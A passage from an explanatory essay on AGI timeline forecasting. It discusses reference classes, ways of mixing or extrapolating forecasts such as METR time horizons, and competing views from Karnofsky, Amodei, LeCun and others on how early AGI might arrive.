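| 2012, when neural networks began to dominate image recognition | 14 | 48% |
| 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3 | 6 | 67% |

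Each starting date is defensible, but counting from 1956 includes decades when computers were too weak to make AGI feasible. Counting from 2020 assumes that language models are the right approach, which is one of the things the forecaster is trying to find out.

Published forecasts differ for similar reasons. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, summarised several methods of forecasting transformative AI, and a tournament team quoted by Hadshar compared them. Cotra's model gave an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, expert surveys gave about 70%, and a method based largely on how long researchers had tried without success gave 20%. Karnofsky himself settled on about two in three.

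#### Discarding, mixing or extrapolating

Some people respond to early milestones by discarding the reference classes that suggest slower progress, while others keep every class and give each a weight. For example, if general-purpose technologies suggested a 10% chance of AGI by 2040, past AI optimism suggested 15%, and AI milestones suggested 60%, using only AI milestones would give 60%, while weighting all three equally would give (10 + 15 + 60) / 3 ≈ 28%.

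Mixing lets the forecaster learn gradually. If recent events were three times as likely under the view based on AI milestones as under either of the others, she should triple its weight. The forecast becomes (10 + 15 + 3 × 60) / 5 = 41%. She can do this without claiming that the slow classes are irrelevant, and a few slow years would give them more weight again.

But mixing does not remove the reference class problem. If she had treated the two slow classes as one, with a chance of 12.5%, and kept equal weights, her starting forecast would have been 36% instead of 28%. Anyone can lower the forecast by dividing slow technologies into more classes, or raise it by dividing fast ones. A forecaster can guard against this by choosing her classes and weights before looking at the results, and by reporting how much the forecast changes under other reasonable choices.

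Extrapolation relies on measured progress instead of comparisons with other technologies. METR's 80% time horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. If it doubles every seven months, roughly the long-run rate for METR's 50% horizon, it will reach a working month of 167 hours in the autumn of 2029. If it doubles every four months, it will get there in the spring of 2028.

Extrapolating simple trends worked fairly well in the 2022 tournament and on ForecastBench. But growth that is about to level off can look exactly like growth that will continue, as one tournament team warned. Extrapolating METR's measure also gives a date for when AI can do month-long software tasks, not for AGI. To estimate an AGI date from it, a forecaster must decide how closely other work resembles software, which is another choice of reference class.

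For a question about capability, mixing seems the most defensible of the three approaches, with extrapolation as one of the views included. Discarding a class makes sense when it is relevant only to a different question. For example, if we ask only when AGI will exist, we can discard the slow spread of electricity, which is about adoption.

### The best arguments on each side

One 2022 tournament team argued for shorter timelines based on past milestones. It said AI researchers had a history of choosing tasks that seemed impossible and completing them within a decade or two, and that they might do the same with the broader abilities in the "advanced AI" question, perhaps by the late 2020s or early 2030s. This is a reasonable argument against treating a task as distant merely because nobody knows how to do it, but it leaves out the tasks that researchers chose and failed to complete.

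Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues instead that AI that is good at programming and research will help build its successors, which will then be better at both. In January 2026 he predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. Because his argument depends on this feedback, it could hold even if past forecasters were not generally too cautious. But AI would have to speed up the whole research process, including the slow parts. Amodei's company also benefits if investors believe his argument.

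Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is sceptical that today's language models can lead to human-level AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, he argues that these models lack an internal model of how the world works and the ability to plan. If so, AI systems could succeed on many language and programming tests without overcoming the main obstacle to human-level AI. His own timeline is not necessarily very long, though. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and might take much longer.

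Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a very early date for powerful AI and still expect its economic effects to take decades, because their argument does not depend on AI lacking some ability. Their view conflicts with an early forecast of AGI only if AI must be widely used to count as AGI.

Sarma and colleagues suggest evidence that could help settle the dispute over language models. LeCun's position will be harder to defend if much larger models do well on new kinds of reasoning and on long projects, but stronger if their benchmark scores rise while they still fail on unfamiliar problems. Researchers would need tests that separate real generalisation from skilful use of familiar patterns, which are hard to design.

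80,000 Hours recommends caution in both directions for people without strong views on these questions. Its review found that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, but the forecasts could neither confirm nor rule out such a date.

#### Correcting other people's forecasts

Alexander warned in 2023 against adjusting forecasts to correct for forecasters' supposed biases. He had noticed that people cited only the biases that supported their own view. Some argued that forecasters fall for hype, so AGI must be later than they say, while others argued that forecasters expect the future to resemble the present, so it must be sooner.

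He also pointed out that many forecasters have already tried to allow for these biases. Someone who moves their date by ten years on a hunch is replacing the considered guesses of hundreds of people with a quick guess of their own. He thought the forecasts he had reviewed were bad, but that an improvised correction would probably be worse.

This is a strong objection to a correction based only on a list of well-known milestones that came early, because such a list doesn't show how large the correction should be. It is weaker against a correction based on how far off the same forecasters were on similar questions. The 2022 tournament provides that measurement for benchmark scores, but nobody has one for AGI dates.

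The objection also doesn't apply when forecasters have plainly missed something, as when the researchers surveyed in 2022 gave future dates for tasks that AI had already done.
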